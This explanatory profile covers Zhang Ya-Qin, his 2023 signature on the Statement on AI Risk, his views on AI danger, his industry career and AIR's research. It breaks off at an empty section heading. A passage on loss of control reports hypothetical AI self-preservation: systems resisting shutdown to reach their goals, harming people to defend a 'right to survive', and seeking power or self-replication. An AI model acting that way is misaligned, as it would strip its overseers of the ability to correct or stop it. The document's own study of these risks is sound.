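# Zhang Ya-Qin and the 2023 Statement on AI Risk

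## What did Zhang Ya-Qin sign in May 2023?

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) is a Chinese computer scientist, chair professor of AI science at Tsinghua University in Beijing and founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Zhang was previously president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, according to the participants' page of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

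At the end of May 2023, Zhang signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." A short preamble appears above it, and the signers' names are listed below.

In the preamble, the Center wrote that experts, journalists and policymakers were already discussing many risks from AI, but that people still found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. It wanted to open up that discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Many researchers in a field can be worried without this being common knowledge, if each worries in private and assumes the others do not.

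The organisers described AI research as being in roughly that condition. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who helped with the statement, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that human extinction had long been a taboo topic among AI researchers, who feared that raising it would harm their careers. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, the New York Times report on the release, that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. He said it was a common misconception, even in the AI community, that there were only a handful of doomers, when in fact "many people privately would express concerns about these things."

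### Who organised it, and how many signed

The idea for the statement came from Krueger, then an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge. In a tweet that CNN (2023) reported, Hendrycks credited Krueger with first proposing it, and Krueger told the Canadian committee, "I initiated a statement." The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, then wrote the text, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published the following week. The center also hosts the page.

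The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. It then went to several of the big AI labs, where some employees signed it. Roose, who gives this account, does not describe how it reached Zhang. The Center for AI Safety checked signatories' identities by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

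The statement came out on 30 May 2023 with more than 350 signatures, according to reports that day by Roose and, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023). The next day TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported more than 370. The list kept growing, and within about a week the Center counted signers from more than two dozen countries, including China.

The Center for AI Safety sorts most of the signatories of its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It lists Zhang with the scientists, as "Professor and Dean, AIR, Tsinghua University", and doesn't mention Baidu. An archived copy from 31 May 2023 has Zhang seventh, behind Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. Zhang is now ninth, because Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu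 are listed higher. The order is not alphabetical. Presumably the Center put first the names it expected readers to recognise or find surprising, and a Tsinghua dean who used to run Baidu would at least be surprising.

### What a signature asserts

Signing the statement means agreeing that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI deserves the same kind of attention as pandemics and nuclear war. Signers must therefore think the risk is real enough to be worth some effort, and that effort could lower it. They don't have to agree on how likely extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance at one in a hundred over this century could sign in good conscience, as could one who puts it at one in two within a decade.

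The sentence also contains no date or mechanism. Extinction "from AI" might happen because people lose control of a very capable system, or because a terrorist uses an obedient one to design a pathogen. Those two cases would need quite different remedies, and the signers did not have to choose between them.

Signatories did not have to agree on a policy. Krueger and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both signed the 22-word statement. Krueger now wants governments to slow or pause AI development internationally, and has called for this to be every nation's top foreign policy priority. Altman at the time favoured government licences for companies that make the largest models, which would let licensed companies keep building them.

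The Center's press release went further than the statement. Its headline was "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which a reader could easily take as a claim about the size of the danger. In the release, Hendrycks also called for "the same level of effort" that the world has put into preventing nuclear war. Zhang did not sign the press release. He signed the statement, in which the word "alongside" places AI in a class of problems without ranking it within that class.

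A signature is also weak evidence of what a signatory thinks about present-day harms. Critics saw the statement as an attempt to make bias and misinformation a lower priority. Hendrycks replied on the day of release that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" In its newsletter, the Center listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization as further risks that need work. It also suggested remedies that would address several of them, such as making developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause.

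### The pause letter of March 2023

Two months earlier, a different non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter that did propose a policy. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists, including Elon Musk, asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They warned of an "out-of-control race" between developers. Few people at the leading labs signed the letter.

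Altman had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, quotes this remark with some amusement, since the new statement's 22 words leave little room for nuance. But the new statement did not call for a pause, and Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Musk's name was not on it at the release.

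It is unclear whether Zhang had also signed the March letter. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, names Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as a signer of both texts. It does not mention Zhang even as a signer of the May statement, so the omission is not evidence that he didn't sign the March letter. His May signature is not evidence that he supported a pause, because the organisers kept all policies out of the statement.

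### Is the text too short to be informative?

Writing in *Fortune* on the day of release, Meyer thought famous people had signed because the statement lacked detail. In Meyer's view, chief executives could sign without giving up any future option, and the warning also made their technology sound powerful, a suspicion that people have raised about industry signers in general. Meyer called the sentence "threadbare" and worried that it would feed a moral panic, which seldom leads to good policy. Roose, in a more neutral news report, also noted that researchers who predict disruption on this scale "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen."

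Hendrycks did not dispute that the text was thin. The Center kept it short so that experts who disagree about the specific risks, or about what to do, could all sign. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," Hendrycks told Roose, because a long list dilutes the message. People also start objecting to small details when a text is longer. Hendrycks hoped that the statement would prompt others to think about policy.

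If the organisers designed the sentence so that people with incompatible views could all accept it, readers can't infer a signer's views from a signature, and the objection stands for anyone who wants to know what Zhang expects to happen. The list does show who was willing to sign, which mattered more in May 2023 than it would now. Zhang, a former president of Baidu, had publicly agreed to a sentence containing the word "extinction", alongside the heads of three leading Western labs. A longer and more precise text might well have attracted fewer signatories of either kind.

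### The other signatories from China

On 31 May, TechNode counted three Chinese experts among the signatories: Zhang, Yi Zeng, and Xianyuan Zhan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. A fourth signatory from Beijing, Brian Tse, was listed by then. Tse, who is not a scientist, runs Concordia AI, an organisation that convenes discussions of AI safety in China.

By October 2024 the list also included Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Hengjin Cai, a computer scientist at Wuhan University. Three more people gave a company as their affiliation: Hongwei Qin, a research director at SenseTime, which is best known for image recognition; Hongyi Zhang, a research scientist at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; and Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the electronics maker HTC. That brings the total to nine, or twelve with three academics in law and philosophy at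 Hong Kong universities. The total depends on what counts as "from China", because the Center lists job titles and employers but not nationalities or places of work. A ByteDance researcher may not live in China, and HTC is a Taiwanese company.

No head of a Chinese AI developer appears among these names. Tse leads a safety organisation, Graylin led the regional business of a hardware firm, and Qin and Hongyi Zhang held research posts. The page ends in a "Show More" button, so a later signature may be hidden, but the Center had good reason to publicise one from a Chinese lab chief. In its press release, it highlighted the chief executives of top AI labs who had signed and pointed out that Meta's leaders had not, but for China it mentioned only "AI professors from Chinese universities". Zhang Ya-Qin, who had left Baidu by then, was the closest to a Chinese industry chief on the list.

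Zeng (2023), one of the Chinese professors who signed, explained the signature within a week in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. Zeng argued that if AI might pose existential risks, researchers should study every such possibility thoroughly and put AI through "extreme and stress testing" to reduce them. Zeng also proposed a Global AI Safety Committee with all countries as members. The one-sentence statement itself proposes no institution, and Zeng's proposal does not bind the other signers.

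### What the signatures did in China

The main claim about the effect of Chinese participation comes from Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They trace the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. They write that prominent Chinese figures took part in international statements and meetings during 2023, including the Statement on AI Risk and Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, and that this "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", though one that ranked below economic growth.

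The story is plausible. Academics in China often carry policy ideas to the leadership, as Singer and colleagues point out, and Tsinghua is unusually well placed to do so. If a Tsinghua dean can sign an American non-profit's warning about extinction and remain dean, colleagues may conclude that the subject is safe to raise. His signature would then help create the "common knowledge" described in the preamble, in a country where misjudging which topics are acceptable can have serious consequences.

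The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for the rest of the paper. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents, which are a solid base for a history of the association. For the effect of the signatures, they offer only a sequence of events. The statement came in May 2023, followed by a joint letter by Chinese and Western scientists in October, the summit in November, and a Party decision in July 2024 to set up a system for supervising AI safety. They treat the statement and the summit together and do not try to separate their effects, although the Chinese government itself took part in the summit and endorsed a declaration there about "catastrophic" harm.

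Singer and colleagues' own account also suggests other possible causes. Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and in 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. Singer and colleagues also suspect that the Party backed the association largely because it wanted a part in international discussions. Their description of the statement itself is slightly imprecise. They put the number of signers at "over 100", well below the first-day count, and say that Chinese "industry leaders" signed, which is a generous description of the company employees on the list.

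The paper profiles four people as notable builders of the association: the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the former diplomat Fu Ying, and Zeng. Zhang is not among them. Only Zeng's profile mentions signing the Center's statement.

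## What reasons has Zhang given for taking the risk seriously?

Zhang explained why he signed in a summer 2023 interview with 水木清华 (Shuimu Tsinghua), Tsinghua's alumni magazine. He said that AI researchers who are unaware of the risk will not take it seriously, and that AI research could bring catastrophe if it got out of control. Once people have that awareness, he said, governments, companies, universities and the public will stay as alert to AI as they are to nuclear weapons and Covid-19, and will regulate it more strictly, which keeps development and risk in balance.

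In the same answer, Zhang said he had not signed the March 2023 pause letter because he thought research was very hard to stop. One company can suspend its work while its rivals carry on, and one country cannot hold back another. This argument leaves open whether a pause would be good if everyone kept to it.

Zhang's reason for signing the May statement was mostly what the signature would achieve, and it doesn't depend on extinction being likely. He calls the risk "catastrophic" when speaking for himself. He uses "extinction" only to describe the statement, and remarks that the word is a very eye-catching choice. He also took the statement to mean that AI poses the same level of risk as nuclear weapons and pandemics, which is closer to the Center's press release than to the sentence he signed.

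Zhang had already stressed awareness at an online World Economic Forum panel in January 2021, where he named three things that would make AI ethics work. The first was the level of awareness, which "has to start from very top", according to Tsinghua AIR's *张亚勤院长* (2021). In the alumni interview, he said he had been talking for twenty years about how to keep AI in line with human values. He added that few Chinese journalists had asked him about risk, and that they usually asked how AI would change industry, where to invest, and how Chinese and American companies were competing.

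### The weeks around the signature

CGTN, the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, ran a 100-second clip of Zhang titled *AI safety and responsibility above all else* on 19 May 2023, eleven days before the Center for AI Safety released the statement. According to the accompanying summary, he says that nations need to put safety and responsibility above all technical and industrial advances. The summary gives no argument for this.

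On 8 June, nine days after the statement's release, AIR held a public discussion at Tsinghua on the impact and risks of AI. The guests were David Krueger, who had proposed the statement, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Zhang moderated, according to Tsinghua AIR's *The Future Is Here* (2023). Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023) adds that all three had recently signed the statement.

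In that account, AIR credits the three professors jointly with identifying three dangers:

- Nobody fully understands why modern AI works as well as it does, so people cannot explain how it operates or manage the risk of it running out of control.
- People cannot reliably predict what such systems will do. That may be acceptable in a chatbot that only answers questions, but it would be catastrophic in a system that controlled nuclear weapons or biotechnology, or took part in military operations.
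- AI development is moving much faster than safety research, and the companies that control it often neglect safety in order to maximise profits.

AIR attributes other remarks to individual speakers. Tegmark suggested using AI to make AI easier to understand, for instance by having it produce mathematical proofs of its own safety. Krueger said that AI is not a zero-sum game and that humans should slow the "AI arms race". Zhang opened by asking how far away we were from "Life 3.0", Tegmark's term for an era of technology that can learn and redesign its own hardware. AIR also credits Zhang alone with the "3R" principles, under which AI development should be responsive, resilient and responsible.

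Zhang made most of the same points himself in the alumni interview a few weeks later. This matters because a joint list is poor evidence of what the moderator thinks, especially when both guests are known for their warnings about AI. In the interview, he called AI a black box, saying that people sometimes know what it does but not why, and may go ahead even when they understand only 30 or 40 percent of what it does. He also said that nobody can fully foresee what a generative model will produce, and advised banks and operators of other critical systems to be conservative about using generative AI.

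Zhang described the gap between development and safety more mildly than the joint list did. He said humanity has two kinds of wisdom, one for inventing technology and one for steering it, and that the second has fallen slightly behind. He did not blame companies or their profits for this.

The 3R principles add little to the case for concern, because they are a code of conduct for a research institute that even a scientist worried only about privacy could adopt. As AIR reports them, they require researchers to think about what a technology means and could lead to, and to place ethics and values above technology. The alumni magazine explains the three words in Chinese, roughly as responding actively, adapting to developments and holding to values.

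### The comparison with nuclear technology

Zhang's best-known remark on AI risk in English compares AI with nuclear technology. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote him as saying that "every technology is like nuclear technology", and that, given the choice, it might have been "best not to discover dangerous materials like uranium and radium". They put "Referring to AI" in square brackets before the quotation. They were looking for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. On its own, the remark sounds like regret that anyone invented AI.

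Their reference list cites a 2023 issue of *Internet Weekly*, under the same title as the alumni interview, and the Chinese sentence appears in that interview. The interviewer, Zhong Xiubin, had asked how scientists and engineers could learn which technologies to be wary of. Zhang first described AIR's research topics, then said that the challenge came with all technologies, not only AI, which led into the sentence about uranium and radium.

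Zhang then listed precedents from other technologies. Nuclear science gave doctors magnetic resonance imaging but also produced weapons that can destroy humanity, and laws against those weapons followed. The major powers agreed to ban chemical and biological weapons, and countries now forbid using gene editing to alter species, especially humans. He concluded that technology needs clear basic rules, and that AI in particular has become unpredictable now that it can generate new things.

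The bracketed words are therefore only partly right. The whole interview was about AI, and Zhang clearly meant the comparison to cover it. But he was making a general point about technologies that can both help and harm, and he concluded that people should regulate them. His history is also too optimistic about nuclear weapons, the most important example. Several countries still have them despite the treaties, and the world has lived with the danger for eighty years.

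Zhang made the comparison again in March 2025 at the Boao Forum for Asia, a yearly conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. According to Chen's article, *中国工程院院士张亚勤在博鳌接受《环球时报》专访*, he told the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, that people should start treating AI risk as seriously as nuclear weapons. The article's examples are deepfakes, "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact) and harmful information, which are real problems but do not resemble nuclear war.

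When Chen asked for the greatest risk in AI development at present, Zhang named "AI isolation", in which countries use geopolitics to split the technology into separate systems. He said people could overcome all the technical risks. His answer is surprising because he had just brought up nuclear weapons, but it does not rule out a greater danger later, since the question was about the present.

### How Zhang thinks a catastrophe could happen

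Zhang's most consistent argument is that AI becomes more dangerous as it moves from screens into machines and living bodies. He made it at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin on 27 June 2023, four weeks after the statement. He spoke mostly about the promise of generative AI, but at the end he described AIR's work on putting large models into phones and robots, and said that this "poses significant risks". He warned that connecting the information world to the physical and biological worlds would bring "a plethora of safety issues and risks". The transcript is in Tsinghua AIR's *2023夏季达沃斯* (2023).

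A year later, Zhang (2024) gave the idea more structure in *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"). He singles out three kinds of AI that will need stronger control, better explanations of their behaviour and more effective governance once people deploy them on a large scale: autonomous agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves; embodied systems, such as robots and driverless cars; and biological systems, which link AI models to brains and bodies.

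The same paper contains Zhang's most specific hints about loss of control. He writes that, to avoid "catastrophic risks", no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should act to increase its own power unduly. He does not say why a system might try to do these things.

His wording is close to that of a joint statement he had signed earlier in 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which warned that unsafe development, deployment or use of AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks". In his own paper, Zhang also links unsafe development, deployment or use to catastrophe, but he leaves out "existential". The omission may mean nothing in a short paper mainly about technology and industry, but he made the same choice of word in the alumni interview.

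Zhang set out the argument most fully in a lecture at Tsinghua on 5 December 2025, which the alumni magazine printed as Zhang (2026). He went through the three areas from least to most dangerous. In the information world, people already use AI for deepfakes and deception, and false content can become training data for new models, which then produce more of it. Zhang thought these risks were still controllable. In the physical world, people will connect models and agents to vehicles, robots, drones and military systems, where loss of control or malicious use would do more damage. The risk would be greatest in the biological world, if chips or sensors linked human brains to AI and someone misused the connection or people lost control of it.

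### Do these dangers add up to extinction?

For these dangers to lead to human extinction, AI must become very capable, and people must put it in charge of things that matter. Control must then fail in a way that people cannot repair, and the damage must reach everyone. Zhang predicts the first two steps. He expects AI to outperform nearly all people at nearly all tasks within 15 to 20 years, and he describes how it will spread into vehicles, weapons and bodies while its makers still can't explain its behaviour.

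He largely leaves out the other two. In the lecture, he says loss of control and misuse might happen but does not explain how they would come about or why people could not switch the system off. A fleet of faulty robots could kill many people and still leave survivors to fix the fault. In the passage, he gives a step-by-step mechanism only for false information, which belongs to the area he considers controllable.

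His biological example is also an odd one to rank highest. Most discussion of AI, biology and extinction is about pathogens, because a disease can spread from person to person. A brain implant that went wrong would harm the people who had one, and could threaten humanity only if nearly everyone had one.

Zhang also doubts that machines will become self-aware and end up controlling humans, as in Hollywood films. He told the alumni magazine that AI matches people in perception and will come close in reasoning, but has no emotions or consciousness. When Zhong asked if he was certain, he said no, because nobody knows where consciousness comes from. He said people can only choose whether to believe in machine consciousness, and he chose not to.

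An AI system doesn't need to be conscious to escape human control. Yoshua Bengio, another signer of the statement, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that control could fail when an AI receives a goal that implies keeping itself running. Such a system would resist shutdown because it couldn't reach its goal if switched off, whether or not it felt anything. Wasil and Durgin quote this testimony, along with Chinese scientists who describe similar mechanisms. Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University wrote in 2020 of AI systems that might harm people to defend their own "right to survive".

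Zhang may accept an argument of this kind. His rule against AI systems seeking power makes most sense if they might do so without anyone asking them to. In the December lecture he also described the properties that would make such behaviour dangerous, defining an agent as a system that learns without fixed rules, improves through repetition and carries its skills over to new tasks. But he presented these properties as the goals of the field and did not connect them with the risks he listed at the end.

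In September 2025, Zhang also took a "rationally optimistic" view and expressed strong confidence that people can control AI, according to Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance's *Zhu Min in Dialogue with Zhang Yaqin* (2025). He was speaking publicly with Zhu Min, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund. His reasons, in the school's summary, were that humans define the algorithms and that the long-run effects of three industrial revolutions had been mostly positive.

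Neither reason is strong. Humans write the algorithms that train a model, but Zhang had said in 2023 that they don't understand why the resulting model behaves as it does. The industrial revolutions are evidence about jobs and living standards, but they can't show that a technology able to kill everyone would be safe, since nobody would have survived a failure to record it.

In the December lecture he gave a third reason, that humans have a special ability to invent advanced tools and to manage them. In 2023 he had said that people were slightly behind in managing them. The remarks are compatible, since people can be behind and still catch up, but he now emphasized the ability more than the gap. He still called for the smartest people to work on the problem and for a global system of governance.

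Zhang does not give a probability of extinction or of any smaller catastrophe in these interviews, papers and talks. His numerical estimates are of how soon AI will reach certain abilities, and they don't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. A person can expect machines to surpass humans within twenty years and still think it very likely that humans will stay in control.

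## How does the signature fit a career in the technology industry?

Before he warned about AI, Zhang spent about thirty years in technology research and business. He trained as an electrical engineer and became known for his work on compressing digital video so that it can be stored and sent. He then spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he was chief scientist and managing director of Microsoft Research Asia, its Beijing laboratory, and later chairman of Microsoft China. He has more than 60 US patents and 500 papers, according to AsiaInfo Technologies' *Annual Report 2025*, which profiles him as a board member.

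Zhang was president of Baidu from September 2014 to October 2019. He worked with its founder, Robin Li, to expand the search company into cloud computing, chips and self-driving cars. Baidu shares its self-driving technology with other firms through a platform called Apollo, and AsiaInfo still lists Zhang as chairman of the Apollo Alliance, a group of those firms.

### What AIR does

Zhang founded Tsinghua AIR after he retired from Baidu. In June 2023, he told the World Economic Forum's "Summer Davos" meeting that AIR's staff do basic research, but that much of their work applies that research to real-world problems. AIR lists its three main fields as robots and self-driving vehicles, connected devices, and medicine, including drug discovery. It also aims to train future chief technology officers.

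Baidu helps with the driving research. Hundreds of Apollo cars collect data on Chinese roads, but Zhang said this was still far too little data. Developers want cars to avoid accidents, so they have few accidents to train on. AIR uses generative AI to create rare and dangerous situations, trains the driving software on them in simulation, and then applies the results on real roads.

In biology, AIR built BioMedGPT, a fairly small model with 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). AIR trained it on scientific papers, patents and data on proteins, genes and cells. Researchers can adapt it to predict the shape of a protein or how a drug molecule will attach to one.

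In its account of the talk, AIR names Baidu as a partner but does not say who funds the institute. The partnership therefore doesn't show how much AIR depends on Baidu's money.

### DAPO, a training method developed with ByteDance

AIR also has a joint laboratory with ByteDance. In March 2025 researchers from the two organisations and the University of Hong Kong published *DAPO*, which describes a way to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI and DeepSeek had already built such models but had not disclosed important details of the training. The researchers also released their code and 17,000 maths problems for anyone to use.

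The method is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and a simple rule gives each answer 1 point if its final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The program then subtracts the average score for that problem from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is −0.5, so each right answer gets a value of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

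When the researchers tried this with an existing recipe, their model scored only 30 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. DeepSeek had reached 47 from the same starting model. They made several changes, two of which are easy to explain:

- If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every answer equals the average and the model learns nothing. The new method throws such problems out and draws others until the batch is full. The researchers added this change last, and it raised the score from 42 to 50.
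- Training normally limits how much one step can raise the probability of a word, typically to a fifth more than before. A word with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while a word at 0.9 has no effective limit. Models therefore settle on familiar phrases and stop exploring. The researchers loosened the upper limit.

The finished model beat DeepSeek's in half as many training steps. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a later paper on training models to reason, gives the full author list in its references, where Zhang is 31st of 35. He may have had little to do with the details, but he agreed to be named as an author and his institute co-led the work.

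DAPO is research into making AI more capable, and publishing all of it helps every developer, including careless ones. This doesn't contradict the Statement on AI Risk, which doesn't call for a halt to AI development. But it is in tension with Zhang's view that people's ability to steer technology has fallen behind their ability to invent it, because work like this widens that gap. However, open release also lets outside researchers study how such training changes a model, which they could not do with OpenAI's training.

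### His current posts

Zhang sits on the boards of at least four listed companies, in each case as a non-executive director, who oversees the managers but doesn't run the business:

- WPP, the British advertising group, appointed him in January 2021, according to WPP's *Notice of 2026 Annual General Meeting* (2026). Shareholders re-elected him in May 2026, as WPP's *Results of AGM* (2026) confirms.
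- AsiaInfo, which makes software for Chinese telecoms operators, appointed him in December 2018.
- Chinasoft International, an IT services company, named him as a director in Chinasoft International's *Annual Report 2023* and again in Chinasoft International's *Announcement of Poll Results of Annual General Meeting* (2026).
- Horizon Robotics, which sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers, lists him in Horizon Robotics' *Date of Board Meeting* (2026), a notice from August 2026 that gives no start date.

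He had also been a director of Fortescue, an Australian mining company, but left in November 2022, according to Zonebourse's *Gouvernance Fortescue Ltd*.

Sources differ slightly on his post at AIR. AsiaInfo calls him its director, and Tsinghua PBCSF's *Min Zhu and Zhang Ya-Qin Discuss the “AI+” Era* (2025) calls him its president. Both are ordinary translations of 院长, AIR's own title for him, which others translate as "dean". In March 2026, WPP called him only a professor there. He most likely still heads the institute, since companies have little reason to keep up with university titles. For the same reason, AsiaInfo's biography is weaker evidence.

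### Enthusiasm and forecasts

At Summer Davos, four weeks after the statement came out, Zhang spoke on a panel called "Generative AI: Friend or Foe". He said ChatGPT was the first software to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. In his view, it was not yet artificial general intelligence, but it offered a path to it. He compared GPT to operating systems such as Windows and iOS, because companies would build models and apps for their own industries on top of it. Nearly a hundred Chinese companies had started work on generative AI in about six months.

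According to AIR's Chinese summary, Zhang also said that the industry had run only 5 of a marathon's 42 kilometres, and that the AI era should give entrepreneurs, researchers and companies more confidence. AIR used the remark about confidence as its headline, but it does not appear in the English transcript. In the transcript, Zhang ends with his warning about the physical and biological worlds. AIR's summary omits that warning, so anyone who read only the summary would have seen him as a promoter of AI with no apparent worries.

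By March 2025 Zhang was predicting that robots might outnumber people within ten years. He told Chen of the *Global Times* that by then robots' "brains" would be mature, their limbs would use better materials, and they would cost about as much as a phone, so everyone would want one and be able to afford it. People might work only two or three days a week. Some decades later, each person might have ten robots, though Zhang included purely virtual assistants, which makes the number much easier to reach. He also thought that China, a follower or bystander in the first three industrial revolutions, could lead the fourth.

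In the same interview, Zhang defined AGI as AI that surpasses over 95 percent of people at over 95 percent of tasks. He expected it in 15 to 20 years, in three stages. "Information intelligence", meaning human-level conversation, images and video, would take about 5 years. "Physical intelligence", in robots, would take about 10. "Biological intelligence", which links models to living bodies through brain–computer interfaces, would take 15 to 20.

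Six months later, at the end of September 2025, he gave about 4 years for the first stage, information intelligence, and kept the same number of years for the other two, according to Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance. This moved information intelligence from about 2030 to about 2029. Taken literally, his estimates also put the other stages six months later, but the numbers are round. His forecast hardly changed in 2025, and in June 2023 he had described only a path to AGI, with no date.

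Zhang's forecast of 15 to 20 years can also mislead, because it is that long mainly to include brain–computer interfaces as the last stage. AI could surpass most people at most tasks without such interfaces. Someone worried about very capable software would look at his first stage, which he expects before 2030.

### Do builders warn because they know the technology?

The most charitable explanation for the signature is that Zhang has worked closely with the technology. His warnings do follow his own work, since he worries most about AI in machines and bodies, and AIR puts AI into robots and cars and applies it to medicine. He also points out that accident data is missing, so driving systems have the least data on the situations that matter most, which is the sort of thing a person learns by trying to build a safe car.

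This experience is less useful for judging the risk of extinction. Makers of driverless cars learn from crashes and correct the software, which works only if the first failures are small enough to survive. Zhang's ranking of dangers also does not draw much on his institute's biology research, because he ranks brain implants highest and AIR's model works with proteins and drug molecules.

Experience of building AI can't settle the matter, since people with similar careers disagree. Meta's leaders, for example, also build AI but did not sign.

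### Was the warning a form of marketing?

Critics made a harsher argument in the week of the statement. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Like other critics, Baker thought the warning drew attention away from present harms. Baker counted exploited workers, stolen data and the resources AI consumes among them. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signers to people in a fight who shout "hold me back!", and thought companies were bluffing while they increased their control of the industry. Rushkoff later softened this a little, writing that the signers, or most of them, meant well.

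Besides his "yes/and" answer on present harms, Hendrycks compared the signers to the atomic scientists who warned the world about their own invention. The comparison is only a partial answer to the charge of bad faith because, unlike the atomic scientists, several of the signers were selling the technology they warned about.

Zhang ran no AI company when he signed, and had left Baidu three and a half years earlier. The Org's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, an undated biography from his time at Fortescue, calls him founder and chairman of Blue Entropy, a technology consultancy in Seattle, but a consultancy has little to gain from making AI sound deadly. WPP, AsiaInfo and Chinasoft, on whose boards he sat in 2023, were not developing the largest models, so expensive rules for those models would not have protected these companies from rivals.

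His financial interest in AsiaInfo is also tiny. AsiaInfo Technologies' *Interim Report 2026* (2026) lists him as holding options on 112,000 shares, about 0.01 percent of the company. The report covers only AsiaInfo, so it doesn't show whether he kept any shares in Baidu or Microsoft.

The idea that he wanted to protect established firms fits his conduct especially badly. At Davos he welcomed the hundred new companies and, according to AIR's summary, said that a good market is fully competitive. The joint laboratory then gave away a training method that bigger competitors had kept secret. He also didn't need talk of extinction to make AI sound impressive. He was already telling audiences that it was the new Windows, and he later said that people working with machines might have an IQ of 1,200.

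A weaker version of the charge is somewhat plausible. An institute for AI research gains when governments and students think AI matters more than anything else, and a warning about extinction encourages that belief whatever the signer intended. Zhang's ties to AI businesses have also become closer since 2023. AsiaInfo now follows what it calls an "AI First" strategy. In the first half of 2026, its total revenue fell by 15 percent, but revenue from the division that sells AI systems to other industries grew by 65 percent. In August it agreed to work with Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, on AI agents for companies, according to AsiaInfo's *Announcements & Notices*. Because of these ties, a warning from Zhang today deserves a little more suspicion than the one he signed in 2023.

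### Safety as a condition of growth

Zhang's words best support a third explanation, that he wants AI to spread and thinks it must be safe to do so. He told the *Global Times* that the goal of autonomous driving was clearly cars that need no driver, and that the obvious challenge was safety. People won't buy a driverless car they expect to crash. *Asia Times* reported that on a 2023 panel with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Zhang and the computer scientist John Hennessy said AI could improve people's lives if used properly. Zhang's reason for signing was similar: to keep development and risk in balance.

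It would also explain why he named "AI isolation" as the greatest current risk. He said separate national systems would be bad for everyone's development, and he credited globalisation with the world's past growth. Someone thinking mainly about extinction would probably have answered differently, for example by saying that a split makes it harder for countries to agree on limits.

But growth alone can't explain everything he has signed. A company that wants customers to trust its robots has good commercial reasons to prevent accidents, but few to talk about human extinction. Zhang has since backed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He defines AGI in similar terms, expects it within twenty years, and has spent much of his career trying to bring it about.

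## What has Zhang called for since signing?

Within five months of signing the one-sentence statement in May 2023, Zhang had also signed demands for laws, budgets and institutions, none of which were in the original statement. Most of these demands come from statements he signed with other scientists at a series of meetings he helped to found. He has made fewer and milder proposals on his own.

### The first dialogue

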